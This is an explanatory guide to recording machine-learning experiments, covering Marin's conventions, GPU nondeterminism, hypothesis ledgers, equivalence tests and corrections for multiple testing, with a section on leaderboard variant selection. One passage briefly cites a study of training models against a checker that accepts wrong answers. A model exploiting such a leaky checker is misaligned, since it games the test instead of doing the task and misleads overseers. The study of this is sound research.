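Pipeline tools run the experiment as well as recording it. The researcher describes a chain of steps, such as preparing data, training and testing, and the tool records which output fed which step. Marin's *Executor framework* can also give each step its own software environment. Experimaestro identifies each distinct set of parameters by a hash and runs each set only once. This avoids wasted computing, but a researcher who wants to repeat a configuration to see how much its result varies has to add a parameter that differs between runs, such as a repeat number. For a two-person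 project, a pipeline tool is probably worth learning only if many experiments share the same slow steps.

These tools can record a run's commit, settings and time, but the researcher has to supply what the run was meant to test. Marin's *Experiments* distinguishes between an experiment as the infrastructure handles it, which is a graph of steps, and as the researcher sees it, which is a unit of inquiry with a hypothesis or goal. Google's guide for machine-learning teams describes an experiment as a tested hypothesis that can be reproduced, typically from logged metadata.

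The simplest remedy is a launch script that requires a hypothesis number, or the word "exploring" if there isn't one, before it starts a run. This takes two seconds to type and may be impossible to reconstruct for 120 runs a month later.

### Marin's public experiments

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. Marin's main runs are far larger than those of a small project, but it also runs many small comparisons. A team of two could copy its conventions in a day.

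Each experiment gets an issue, a numbered and dated page where people can comment, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue template in SkillsMP's *run-research*, a copy of Marin's workflow for research done with help from AI agents, has sections for a description, the hypothesis or goal, links and results. The code file's name includes the issue number, as in exp934_hq_vs_pt.py, and running the file produces another that describes the experiment's steps. Many of Marin's entries on Weights & Biases, a tracking service, contain the curves and refer the reader to the issue for the narrative. The workflow also assigns an identifier, such as MOE-HC-001, to each run in a series. The identifier appears in the logbook, the tracking service and the issue, so a reader can find all three with one search.

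In Marin's *Experiment 950*, a fairly typical case, the team had found its 8-billion-parameter model hard to fine-tune and noticed that its weights were unusually large. It suspected the learning-rate schedule, which differed from those of comparable models. The write-up separates two questions, whether the schedule causes the large weights and whether large weights cause the difficulty. To answer them, the team trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models under three listed configurations.

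Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with links and, for many of them, a one-line conclusion. Three tests of adding reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange late in training all ended with "No major improvement compared to control". A method for carrying hyperparameters over to larger models was "not worth it", and a data filter is described as a loose end. Another team could save weeks by reading these conclusions. The issue tracker is a better place to start counting everything Marin tried, because a person curates the reports page and it includes only experiments with at least one run or report.

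Marin's record of its 32-billion-parameter run includes the failures. The final model learned from about 6.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). Marin also names and describes several short rescue attempts and an abandoned final phase of about 1.1 trillion tokens, and says that the total excludes them.

The abandoned phase is a good argument for hashing data. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but did much better when the prompt used a different format. The team traced this to test questions in the training data. It had already corrected the code to remove them, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old dataset. Someone reading a record with only the code version could have concluded that the data was clean, whereas a hash of the files the model read would have matched the old copy. The exact prompt format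 also belongs in the record. The leaked questions used the second format, so the leak lowered the score under the standard prompt, while people usually look for leaks that raise scores.

Marin is a weaker example of recording predictions before a run. Under its template, experimenters state a "hypothesis or goal", and many experiments just compare options and keep the better one, which is fine for engineering decisions. In *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)*, a report on a learning-rate sweep with a half-billion-parameter model, the team writes that the result matches its conjecture, but the report doesn't show when the team formed that conjecture. An issue stating the conjecture and dated before the first run would show that it came before the results.

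The team does publish forecasts for its biggest runs. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a 129-billion-parameter model came within 1% of its preregistered loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a predicted benchmark score, based on runs 300 times smaller, for the 535-billion-parameter model that finished its main training in November 2026. It called the forecast a lower bound because the team would keep improving the model during the run. Those changes could help the forecast come true, so readers need a dated list of them to judge the forecast.

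### Why the same seed can give different numbers

A seed fixes the random choices in a program but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

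GPUs keep more digits but split each sum among many processing units. In atomic operations, the units add their parts to the total in whatever order they finish, which can differ between two runs on the same machine. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) set every seed and got the same random numbers each time, but their standard deviation, calculated on a GPU, varied from run to run.

Changing the machine can introduce more differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that standard matrix multiplication libraries usually give the same answer on repeated runs on one device, but choose among many methods depending on the GPU type and the shape of the matrices. Changing the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) can therefore also change the rounding. Many NVIDIA GPUs also round inputs to a shorter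 format called TF32 even when the program specifies full precision, so the record above lists TF32 as off.

The differences start out tiny, but training can magnify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one bit of a network's initial weights led to a very different final network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that networks trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different individual predictions. Deterministic settings prevent variation on one type of GPU but not between types. They may also slow the program, because they replace atomic operations with alternatives. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) measures the slowdown.

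A training run can be repeated exactly with enough control. Kilaru and Hall (2025) report in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* that the 8-billion-parameter Marin model stayed reproducible to the last bit despite interruptions in training. It ran on Google's TPU chips, with software that fixed the random numbers and the order of the data.

A small team rarely needs that much. In the layer-3 test, rounding matters only for sums where two of the network's answers nearly tie, so retesting a saved network should give almost the same gap. But retraining from seed 103 on another GPU could give a network that works differently inside, so the team should save the trained weights rather than rely on the seed to recreate them. It should also repeat one configuration about five times before a sweep, because differences smaller than the spread of those repeats can't be distinguished from run-to-run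 variation.

An odd number can come from a bug rather than rounding noise. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a fault in which the measured size of a set of weights suddenly collapsed. It appeared in about one run in ten, and in those runs at one step in 10,000. The cause was incorrect arithmetic in a calculation split across devices. A team with five runs would have a 59% chance of never seeing such a fault. If the fault appeared in one run and the team deleted that run as noise, it would lose its only evidence of the bug.

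### Documentation in 56,800 papers

Published AI papers are much better documented than they were ten years ago. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The share of papers with at least five of seven documentation items, including the experimental setup, hardware and software versions, rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% had all seven in 2024.

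The study's most quotable finding is that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but nobody reran those papers. Coakley and colleagues took success rates from an earlier replication study, 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data only, and applied them to each year's mix of papers. For 2024 the sum is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% from five in fifteen. A 95% confidence interval for six out of seven is about 49% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that the rates stayed constant for a decade, and it adds nothing for papers with private data. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The trend in code sharing is much better established, although a paper counted as sharing code if it mentioned a link, even if the code was incomplete.

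Conferences introduced checklists during this period to encourage better documentation, but the study found no general sign that documentation improved faster as a result. Of 35 combinations of item and conference, only 15 improved faster after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The exception was the reporting of hardware details, which improved faster at every conference.

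The original checklist also included whether a paper stated a hypothesis and a prediction. Coakley and colleagues dropped both items because, in the 400 hand-labelled papers they used to develop the method, either "yes" or "no" was too rare to test the language model on. So the study measures how often researchers share what is needed to repeat a run, but not how often they record what the run was meant to test.

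## Giving each hypothesis a status and revising it

A colleague who wants to know whether layer 3 matters for carrying should be able to find the answer in the hypothesis ledger, without reading hundreds of run records. The ledger lists every hypothesis tested in the project, with the versions, tests, model size and current status of each. For the invented project, it would be about two pages long.

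### Seven statuses

Each row covers one version of a hypothesis and one prediction. It lists the claim, the prediction with its pass threshold, the commit that locked the plan, the model's size, the run numbers, the result with its interval, and a status.

| Status | When a hypothesis gets it | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | The team has fixed the plan and hasn't seen the result | Run the test |
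| Supported | The controls behaved and the result met the pass bar | Test it on other or larger models |
| Falsified | The controls behaved and the result clearly missed the bar | Stop, or write a new version |
| Inconclusive | The controls behaved but the result is too uncertain to call | Register a larger test, or stop |
| Invalid | A control failed or a bug corrupted the data | Repair the method and test again on new data |
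| Deferred | No registered test has run and the team hasn't scheduled one | Note the reason and any screening results |
| Superseded | A better test or a clearer version has replaced this one | Link to the replacement and keep the old result |

The team should check the controls before looking at the main result. Otherwise it will probably search harder for faults in the tests that failed than in the ones that succeeded. The registration for layer 3 used "inconclusive" for a test with a failed control, but a separate "invalid" status is more useful because more data can settle an inconclusive test but won't fix an invalid one.

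The 17 hypotheses that the invented project dropped after its screens are deferred rather than falsified, because none of them had a registered test.

A hypothesis marked "falsified" keeps that status even after the team writes a new version. If "superseded" could replace "falsified", a team could remove failures from its record by rewording the hypotheses. The team should also record each change of status as a new dated line rather than edit the old row. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the memory that AI agents write for themselves, grades 72 results against 19 pre-registrations. It automates part of the record-keeping with a script that builds the tables from the result files, so nobody can mistype a verdict.

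Validity checks should concern the data. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models turn a psychological theory into more similar programs when they receive it as labelled instructions instead of prose. Each of its two hypotheses had 13 validity checks, one of which required every run to finish on the first attempt. The second hypothesis failed that check because three runs stopped when a timestamp-verification program timed out. The software marked the whole stage "INVALID", although all 320 samples were complete. Panossian reports this label separately from the scientific verdict, "not supported". Overruling the label did no harm here, since the two hypotheses together met only 19 of 108 criteria. Readers would have had more reason to object if the prediction had succeeded.

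### Comparing the interval with the pass bar

A result is only an estimate, so the team should compare its whole confidence interval with the pass bar. Suppose a team predicts that a probe will score at least 0.10 higher on a trained network than on an untrained one. Three possible results would lead to three different statuses:

| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.20 | Supported |
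| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Falsified |
| 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |

In the second row, the gap is clearly above zero but smaller than predicted. In the third, the estimate is above the threshold and significantly different from zero. A careless team would report this as a success, but the true gap could easily be 0.05. If the team had predicted a gap below 0.10, the first two statuses would swap.

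With a 90% interval, a true gap of exactly 0.10 would lead to "supported" about 5% of the time and to "falsified" about 5% of the time. The width of the interval depends on how many networks the team trains. If n networks have gaps with a standard deviation of s, the interval extends on each side of the average by

t × s / √n

where t is about 2.13 for 5 networks and 1.73 for 20. If s is 0.04, this comes to 0.038 for 5 networks and 0.015 for 20. A team with five networks therefore needs an average gap of about 0.14 to support the prediction. If it expects a gap of 0.12, it will probably end up with an inconclusive result, and it can find this out before it fixes the plan.

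The plan for layer 3 had no interval rule. Suppose its five networks show gaps of 38.1, 24.0, 34.2, 41.0 and 31.7 points. The average is 33.8, so the result meets the registered thresholds of 30 on average and 15 in each network. But the 90% interval runs from 27.6 to 40.0, which includes 30. The status is still "supported", because the team has to follow the rule it registered. The row should show the interval, and the next plan should use the stricter rule.

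Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, registered an interval rule for a study of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Holonomy measures how much the space of activations twists around a small loop. Richards predicted that planes built from two active features of a sparse autoencoder would have more holonomy than planes built from one active and one inactive feature. The interval fell wholly below the threshold, so the prediction was false. The planes with two active features had roughly a quarter less holonomy. Recording only "falsified" would leave out this reversal, which is another reason to put the interval in the ledger.

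Richards also had a fourth verdict, "undefined", for comparisons that turned out to be impossible. It applied to a prediction about the order of three types of plane, because the study couldn't match all three types for size. A ledger with seven statuses would mark this prediction "invalid".

### Showing that an effect is absent

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. If five networks give an average gap of 0.12 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.26, the result isn't significant, but the true gap could be more than twice the pass bar.

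To show that an effect is absent, a team must first choose a margin m, the smallest effect that would matter. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction, using one test against an effect of −m or lower and another against an effect of +m or higher. Both one-sided tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

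*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, set its equivalence margin at 5 percentage points of success rate. When an interval included zero but extended beyond the margin, the study reported "no difference detected", never "equivalent". The margin was 37% of the only effect the study detected, so two "equivalent" methods could still differ by an amount that some readers would care about. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on automated interpretability, recorded the outcome of one registered test as "not shown" and noted that the scorer couldn't resolve the ranking at that sample size.

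Sometimes only one direction of an effect matters. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether training a model against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers makes the model worse at new tasks. The margin, fixed before the pilot, was 1.5 percentage points. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, so the study could rule out a loss as large as the margin. The paper doesn't claim that the loss is zero, or that the result holds for longer training or for models above about 1.5 billion parameters.

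A simpler rule is to treat a non-significant result as evidence against the hypothesis if the study had enough power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of an assumed size. *VERITAS* (2026), a system of AI agents that tests hypotheses using measurements from images, does this at a power of 80% or more. If the effect exists at the assumed size, such a study misses it 20% of the time. If there is no effect, the result is non-significant 95% of the time. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance beforehand should therefore lower it to

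0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

but someone who started at 80% should lower it only to 46%. That is real evidence against the hypothesis, but the system's label for it, "refuted", is too strong. The rule also leaves open effects smaller than the assumed one.

### What a failed prediction counts against

A prediction can clearly fail even when the hypothesis is true. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the predicted result doesn't appear, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which by logic alone. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

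A small gap in the layer-3 test could mean that the network doesn't need layer 3 for carrying. It could also mean that replacing the layer's output with its average left the carry information intact, or that a later layer compensated for the damage.

The more a team trusted its instrument, the more a failed prediction should lower its confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose the team gives the hypothesis a 50% chance, and the prediction comes true only if both the hypothesis and the instrument are sound. If the team was 90% sure of the instrument, a failed prediction lowers the hypothesis to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it was only 50% sure, the hypothesis falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or about 33%. A positive control, a case where a working instrument must find something, can raise trust in the instrument before the main test.

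*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six cases in which a faulty instrument returned a plausible number. One case tested whether directions linked to refusing a request lie within a three-dimensional "moral" subspace of a language model's activations. As a positive control, the study measured directions already known to be moral. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. At that point in the text, the activations effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, so even an arbitrary direction should score about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45. A low score for refusal would have looked like a finding, even though the instrument could not distinguish moral directions from random ones there. Each of the six faults appeared in only one or two of four models, all in the same research programme,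 so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere.

The freedom to blame the instrument is easy to abuse. Karl Popper warned in the 1930s that anyone can save a theory by adding an assumption after each failure. He accepted such changes only if they made the theory easier to test. In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging successive versions of a theory together instead of judging a single version. He counted a revision as progress if it predicted something new and at least some of the new predictions came true, and he called the research "degenerating" if the revision only explained away the last failure.

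In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. The two proposals were equally reasonable when Le Verrier made them, and only the searches showed which one was right.

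### A claim revised twice in seven domains

A mid-2026 study trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on sequences from seven domains, including Othello games, music by Bach and flight data. It tested the claim that a network's activations contain a feature if and only if the network needs that feature to predict the next token. The researcher compared how well probes could read a feature from trained and untrained networks. An early result fitted the claim, though the researcher hadn't predicted it. The network trained on Bach didn't need the position of the beat, and the gap between trained and untrained networks was only 0.006.

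The researcher committed predictions for two domains to a public repository before training. The first domain was finding a path through 8×8 mazes. A network needs the current cell and the goal to predict the next step, but not the starting cell, so the researcher predicted a gap of at most 0.10 for the starting cell. The actual gap was 0.152.

The researcher then weakened the claim to say that usefulness was still the main reason for a feature to be present, but that networks would also copy input tokens forward whether or not they were useful ("carry-through"). Four days after the first commit, the researcher registered two predictions about web-server logs. The size of a session's first request is an input token, so it should be present, with a gap of at least 0.10. The running count of large responses is neither an input token nor useful, so its gap should be at most 0.10. The first gap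 was 0.168, as predicted, but the second was 0.291. Since the count grows with position in the session, the probe might have been reading position rather than the count. A control added afterwards lowered the gap to 0.220, still more than twice the predicted maximum.

A ledger for the study might look like this:

| Version and claim | Prediction | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1: features are present if and only if the network needs them | Maze: starting cell, gap at most 0.10 | +0.152 | Falsified |
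| v1 | Maze: distance is present | Not found, no figure given | Inconclusive |
| v2: useful features are present, and so are copied inputs | Logs: size of first request, gap at least 0.10 | +0.168 | Supported |
| v2 | Logs: count of large responses, gap at most 0.10 | +0.291, or +0.220 after the later control | Falsified |
| v3: networks carry inputs forward | None yet | – | Deferred |

The study's headline mentions two failed predictions but omits the one about maze distance, which appears briefly in the text and has no row in the results table. The ledger above lists it as inconclusive because the researcher never checked whether the network's steps were legal moves in the maze, and we wouldn't expect a network that hadn't learned to navigate to encode distance. The other statuses rest on averages without intervals, and the gaps come from different layers. If the researcher picked the best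 layer each time, that made it easier to confirm that a feature was present and harder to confirm that one was absent.

The first revision was legitimate by Lakatos's standard because it predicted something new about data the researcher hadn't yet downloaded, and one of the two predictions came true. But the success wasn't very surprising, because transformers are built to move information between positions. The researcher asks whether carry-through just restates this. The control added later was also fair, because it could have rescued the failed prediction but didn't.

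The second revision drops the claim about usefulness and keeps only carry-through, so it predicts less than before, and nobody has tested it on new data. The researcher counts two successes in two advance tests for carry-through, but one of them is the maze result, which gave the researcher the idea and so can't also count as a test of it. That leaves one success. The researcher gives carry-through about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test, which is suitably modest.

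### A failed probe and a separate question

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) kept a failed prediction strictly separate from the attempt to explain it. Gemma-4-31B, an open language model, had to choose between two routes through a set of states described in its prompt. Sion wanted to know whether the model's activations just before its answer contained a particular state on the route it was about to reject.

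To pass, a probe had to beat four baselines on sealed test data, with the lower end of each 95% interval above zero. Under the plan, the result would be insufficient if there were fewer than 180 usable pairs of problems, but there were 293. The probe got both problems right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used only features of the prompt and the model's choice.

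Sion closed the hypothesis as "not met" and declared the test set used up. A separate exploratory study on development data then tested whether the probe could ever have worked. The probe couldn't reliably pick out even states that appeared in the prompt, because it represented each state by its label without context. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model.

A ledger should keep Sion's original verdict and add a dated entry changing the status to "invalid". Teams could misuse such changes to discard unwelcome results, so the evidence for a change should come from a check that doesn't depend on the hypothesis, such as a positive control. Teams should apply the same check to their successes.

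A better probe could read the states, but Sion then found a flaw in the task. Only two states were possible at the relevant step, so a probe could identify the one on the chosen route and infer the other. This shortcut got 81.8% of pairs right, compared with 68.8% for the probe, so Sion redesigned the problems to block it. Before collecting data, Sion also discovered that the plan's chance level of 25% of pairs was wrong, because a simulated guesser that always gave opposite answers within a pair got 50% right.

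The first run of the new design scored 0.399 on its positive control, below the required 0.80, so Sion classed the main result as inconclusive. More training data raised the control score to 0.886. Accuracy on the rejected route was then 0.521, with an interval of 0.480 to 0.557, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This result is exploratory, but it is fairly good evidence that little information about the rejected route can be recovered with this probe under these conditions. Sion decided against another sealed test because 600 new families of problems would have given only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the development data. The whole series cost about $4 in rented computing.

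### Ten hypotheses and their verdicts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 language models on emotional support. They wrote down ten hypotheses before scoring the relevant data, and report six as falsified, two as supported, one as partly supported and one as deferred. They registered the hypotheses only internally, so readers have to take their word for the timing. Eight of the ten show how varied the reasons behind a verdict can be:

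| Hypothesis | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Restraint in giving advice jumps at certain mid-sized models | Effects of 0.05 to 0.40 in four model families, against a bar of 0.55 (fallback 0.50) | Falsified |
| H3 | Safety handling jumps between the smallest models and the next size up | No jump, probably because the smallest models already scored near the top | Falsified |
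| H4 | Emotional calibration improves gradually with size | Largest steps of 0.53 to 0.91 | Falsified |
| H5 | The patterns in H1 and H3 hold across families | Failed because H1 and H3 failed | Falsified |
| H6 | Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, do worse than ordinary models with as many active parameters | The reverse in the raw data, but a bug affected the comparison | Falsified, later exploratory |
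| H7 | Reasoning models don't do systematically better than chat models | Held for three reasoning models | Supported, later superseded |
| H8 | Three abilities emerge in the same order in every family | One never emerged, and the order of the other two varied | Falsified |
| H9 | Model rankings carry over between kinds of emotional support | Average rank correlation of 0.93, against a bar of 0.70 | Supported |

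The effects in the first three rows are values of Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller model, minus the probability that it is lower.

Huang and colleagues argue that a procedure with six failures is more credible than one with ten successes. The failures show that the predictions could fail, but a faulty instrument would produce failures too. The six failures also aren't independent, since H5 was bound to fail once H1 and H3 had failed.

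H6 should count as invalid because some of the ordinary models included their private reasoning in their replies, in 72% of cases for the smallest. Excluding the affected conversations reversed the result for the largest pair of models. H4 illustrates Duhem's problem. One model family in the comparison had sizes of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so even smooth improvement could produce large differences between its models. The data may therefore count against the assumption that a large difference between models means a sudden jump, rather than against gradual improvement.

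After H1 failed, the researchers looked at the other abilities and concluded that the predicted jump was real but occurred in emotional calibration. They label this conclusion exploratory, and it needs a new test. One passage puts the effect at 0.5 or more in all four families but lists values of 0.371 and 0.049 for two of them, while another gives larger figures for the same families. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how confident chatbots are when users mislead them, made more limited claims after its two registered hypotheses failed. It had predicted that models' stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. The paper reports both failures and labels everything else exploratory, except two later registered studies.

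H7 was superseded because of a better experiment. An earlier version of the paper had gone beyond the hypothesis and claimed, based on comparisons between different models, that reasoning makes models worse at holding back advice. When Huang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same 11 models, restraint changed by an average of +0.17 on a ten-point scale (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57). They call this a null result and retracted the claim. The interval supports the retraction well because it excludes an average decline of more than about 0.2 points, but it still allows an improvement of half a point.

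### A ledger that lists unreported runs

Publishing a ledger can reveal experiments that a paper leaves out. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well one language model can convey a concept to another in words. Their appendix lists 32 protocols from July to October 2026, with the date they froze each plan and a note on the result. One entry reads "run; not reported in this draft", and another reads "not run". Several report null results, and one records that a model's saved checkpoints failed a basic check. They scored 0.49 to 0.54 at applying simple planted rules, where guessing gives 0.50, so that test was invalid in the terms used here.

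However, readers can't easily count the failures because 14 of the 32 entries only point to a section or table of the paper. Only seven entries give a hash of the plan. Another seven refer to a separate file, and the other 18 identify a server session or a line in the project's log, which doesn't by itself show whether the plan's text was later changed. A status column and a hash for every row would solve both problems.

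Spangher and colleagues also don't explain in the ledger why they left the one completed experiment out of the draft. It may be unfinished, irrelevant, or at odds with the rest of the paper. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a paper on whether language models give stable judgements when accessed through shared servers, sets a better example. It explains why each excluded run was left out of the analysis and what happened to the data, and its public archive even includes a plan that nobody ran. Anyone who later corrects for the number of tests needs these records as much as those of the successful runs.

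## Allowing for the number of tests

Once a ledger shows how many tests lie behind a result, a reader can work out how impressive the result is.

### The best of several null results

Suppose a team tries a useless method under ten configurations. The true improvement is zero each time, but random variation gives each measured improvement a standard deviation of 2 points. The ten results will average about zero, but the best of them will typically be about 3 points. The expected size of the best result depends on how many independent attempts the team makes:

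| Null results | Expected best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

The bias from keeping the best result grows fastest over the first few attempts. A team that tries six settings and keeps the best gets about half the bias it would get from trying 100. Keeping the best result also inflates real effects. If the method truly adds 4 points under all ten configurations, the best one will show a gain of about 7, and the team should expect a smaller effect when it repeats the test.

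Asking for more evidence doesn't help if the team can choose which evidence to show. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) proves that someone who reports slightly under half of the available datasets can make a useless method look significantly better, and that this gets easier as the number of datasets grows. Suppose a team tests a useless method on 40 datasets and reports the best 20. Those 20 will show an average improvement of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a standard test that treats them as a random sample will give a p-value well below 0.001. Komiyama and Maehara also compared two standard classifiers on 66 real datasets. One was better on most of them, but they could make the other look better by choosing which datasets to report.

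### One published score from 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks language models. Visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and each model's score is estimated from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. It traced 27 private variants to Meta in the period before the Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference abstract, one of these models then entered the public leaderboard in second place.

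The two sides disagree about how much this helps. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, according to their paper's main text, but a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. LMArena also objects, in a technical note called *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the width its designers picked for the curve determined the result. The current version of Singh and colleagues' paper describes simulated votes instead.

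The size of the noise is clearer from a real test, in which Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 95% intervals extend about 21 points either way, so the standard deviation is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical variants would be expected to score 2.0 standard deviations above their true score, or about 21 points. LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, probably because it assumes more votes, which would reduce the expected gain to about 10 points. Either gain can move a model several places in the ranking, but neither is close to 100 points.

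Some of the gain is real. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and if the first really was better, its maker was right to release it, as LMArena rightly points out. But the votes used to choose a variant can't also give an unbiased score for it. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several private variants, but Arena marks a pre-tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after its release. This deals with most of the noise. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants, so readers still can't do the calculation.

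Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it.

### The share of positives that are true

When a team selects hypotheses rather than scores, a smaller share of its findings are true. Suppose a team tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each test has a 50% chance of detecting a true effect (its power) and a 5% chance of passing a false hypothesis. The team can expect 10 × 0.5 = 5 true positives and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false positives, so about 53% of its positives are true.

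Suppose the team tries each hypothesis under five configurations and reports the best result. If the five results are independent, a false hypothesis passes with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and a true one with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The share of passing hypotheses that are true falls to about 32%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Five configurations that use the same trained network and the same prompts share much of their luck. If they always agreed, the extra four would change nothing and the share would stay at 53%. The last column below assumes one-sided tests whose results follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 with one another:

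| | One configuration | Best of five, independent | Best of five, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 5.0 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| False positives | 4.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Share of positives that are true | 53% | 32% | 40% |

Even with a correlation that high, the number of false positives more than doubles. A team can estimate the false-positive rate of its whole search by repeatedly running all five configurations on a negative control, such as shuffled data, and counting how often at least one passes.

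If half of the 100 hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, 91% of the positives would be true with one configuration and 81% with the best of five independent ones. Nobody knows what share of hypotheses in interpretability is true, and it probably varies a lot between teams.

Trying five configurations is still reasonable in a screen because it finds almost twice as many of the true hypotheses, but the positives then need a test on fresh data.

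### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

If the team has a p-value for every test, it can correct for their number. Suppose it has run ten tests and obtained these p-values, in order of size:

0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.04, 0.09, 0.21, 0.48, 0.76

Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, so each p-value has to be at most 0.005, and only the first two pass. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less, however the tests are related.

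The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the positives. Suppose the team accepts every result with a p-value up to 0.024. That gives five positives. If nothing were there to find, ten tests would produce about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 p-values that small, and 0.24 is 4.8% of five. That is below 5%, so all five pass. If the team also accepted the sixth, the sum would be 10 × 0.04 / 6, or 6.7%, which is too high. In general, with m tests and a target rate of q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value satisfies

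p(k) ≤ k × q / m

and accepts the k smallest. A p-value can miss its own threshold and still pass. If the third p-value were 0.016 instead of 0.012, it would be above its threshold of 0.015, but the team would still accept it because the fifth passes.

Now suppose the team had also run 40 tests that it didn't record, all with p-values above 0.05. With 50 tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.001. Benjamini–Hochberg requires 0.001 for the first, 0.002 for the second and so on:

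| P-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, 10 tests | Threshold, 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

Only the first result survives either correction, and it does so narrowly. The other four positive results depended on leaving 40 failures out of the count.

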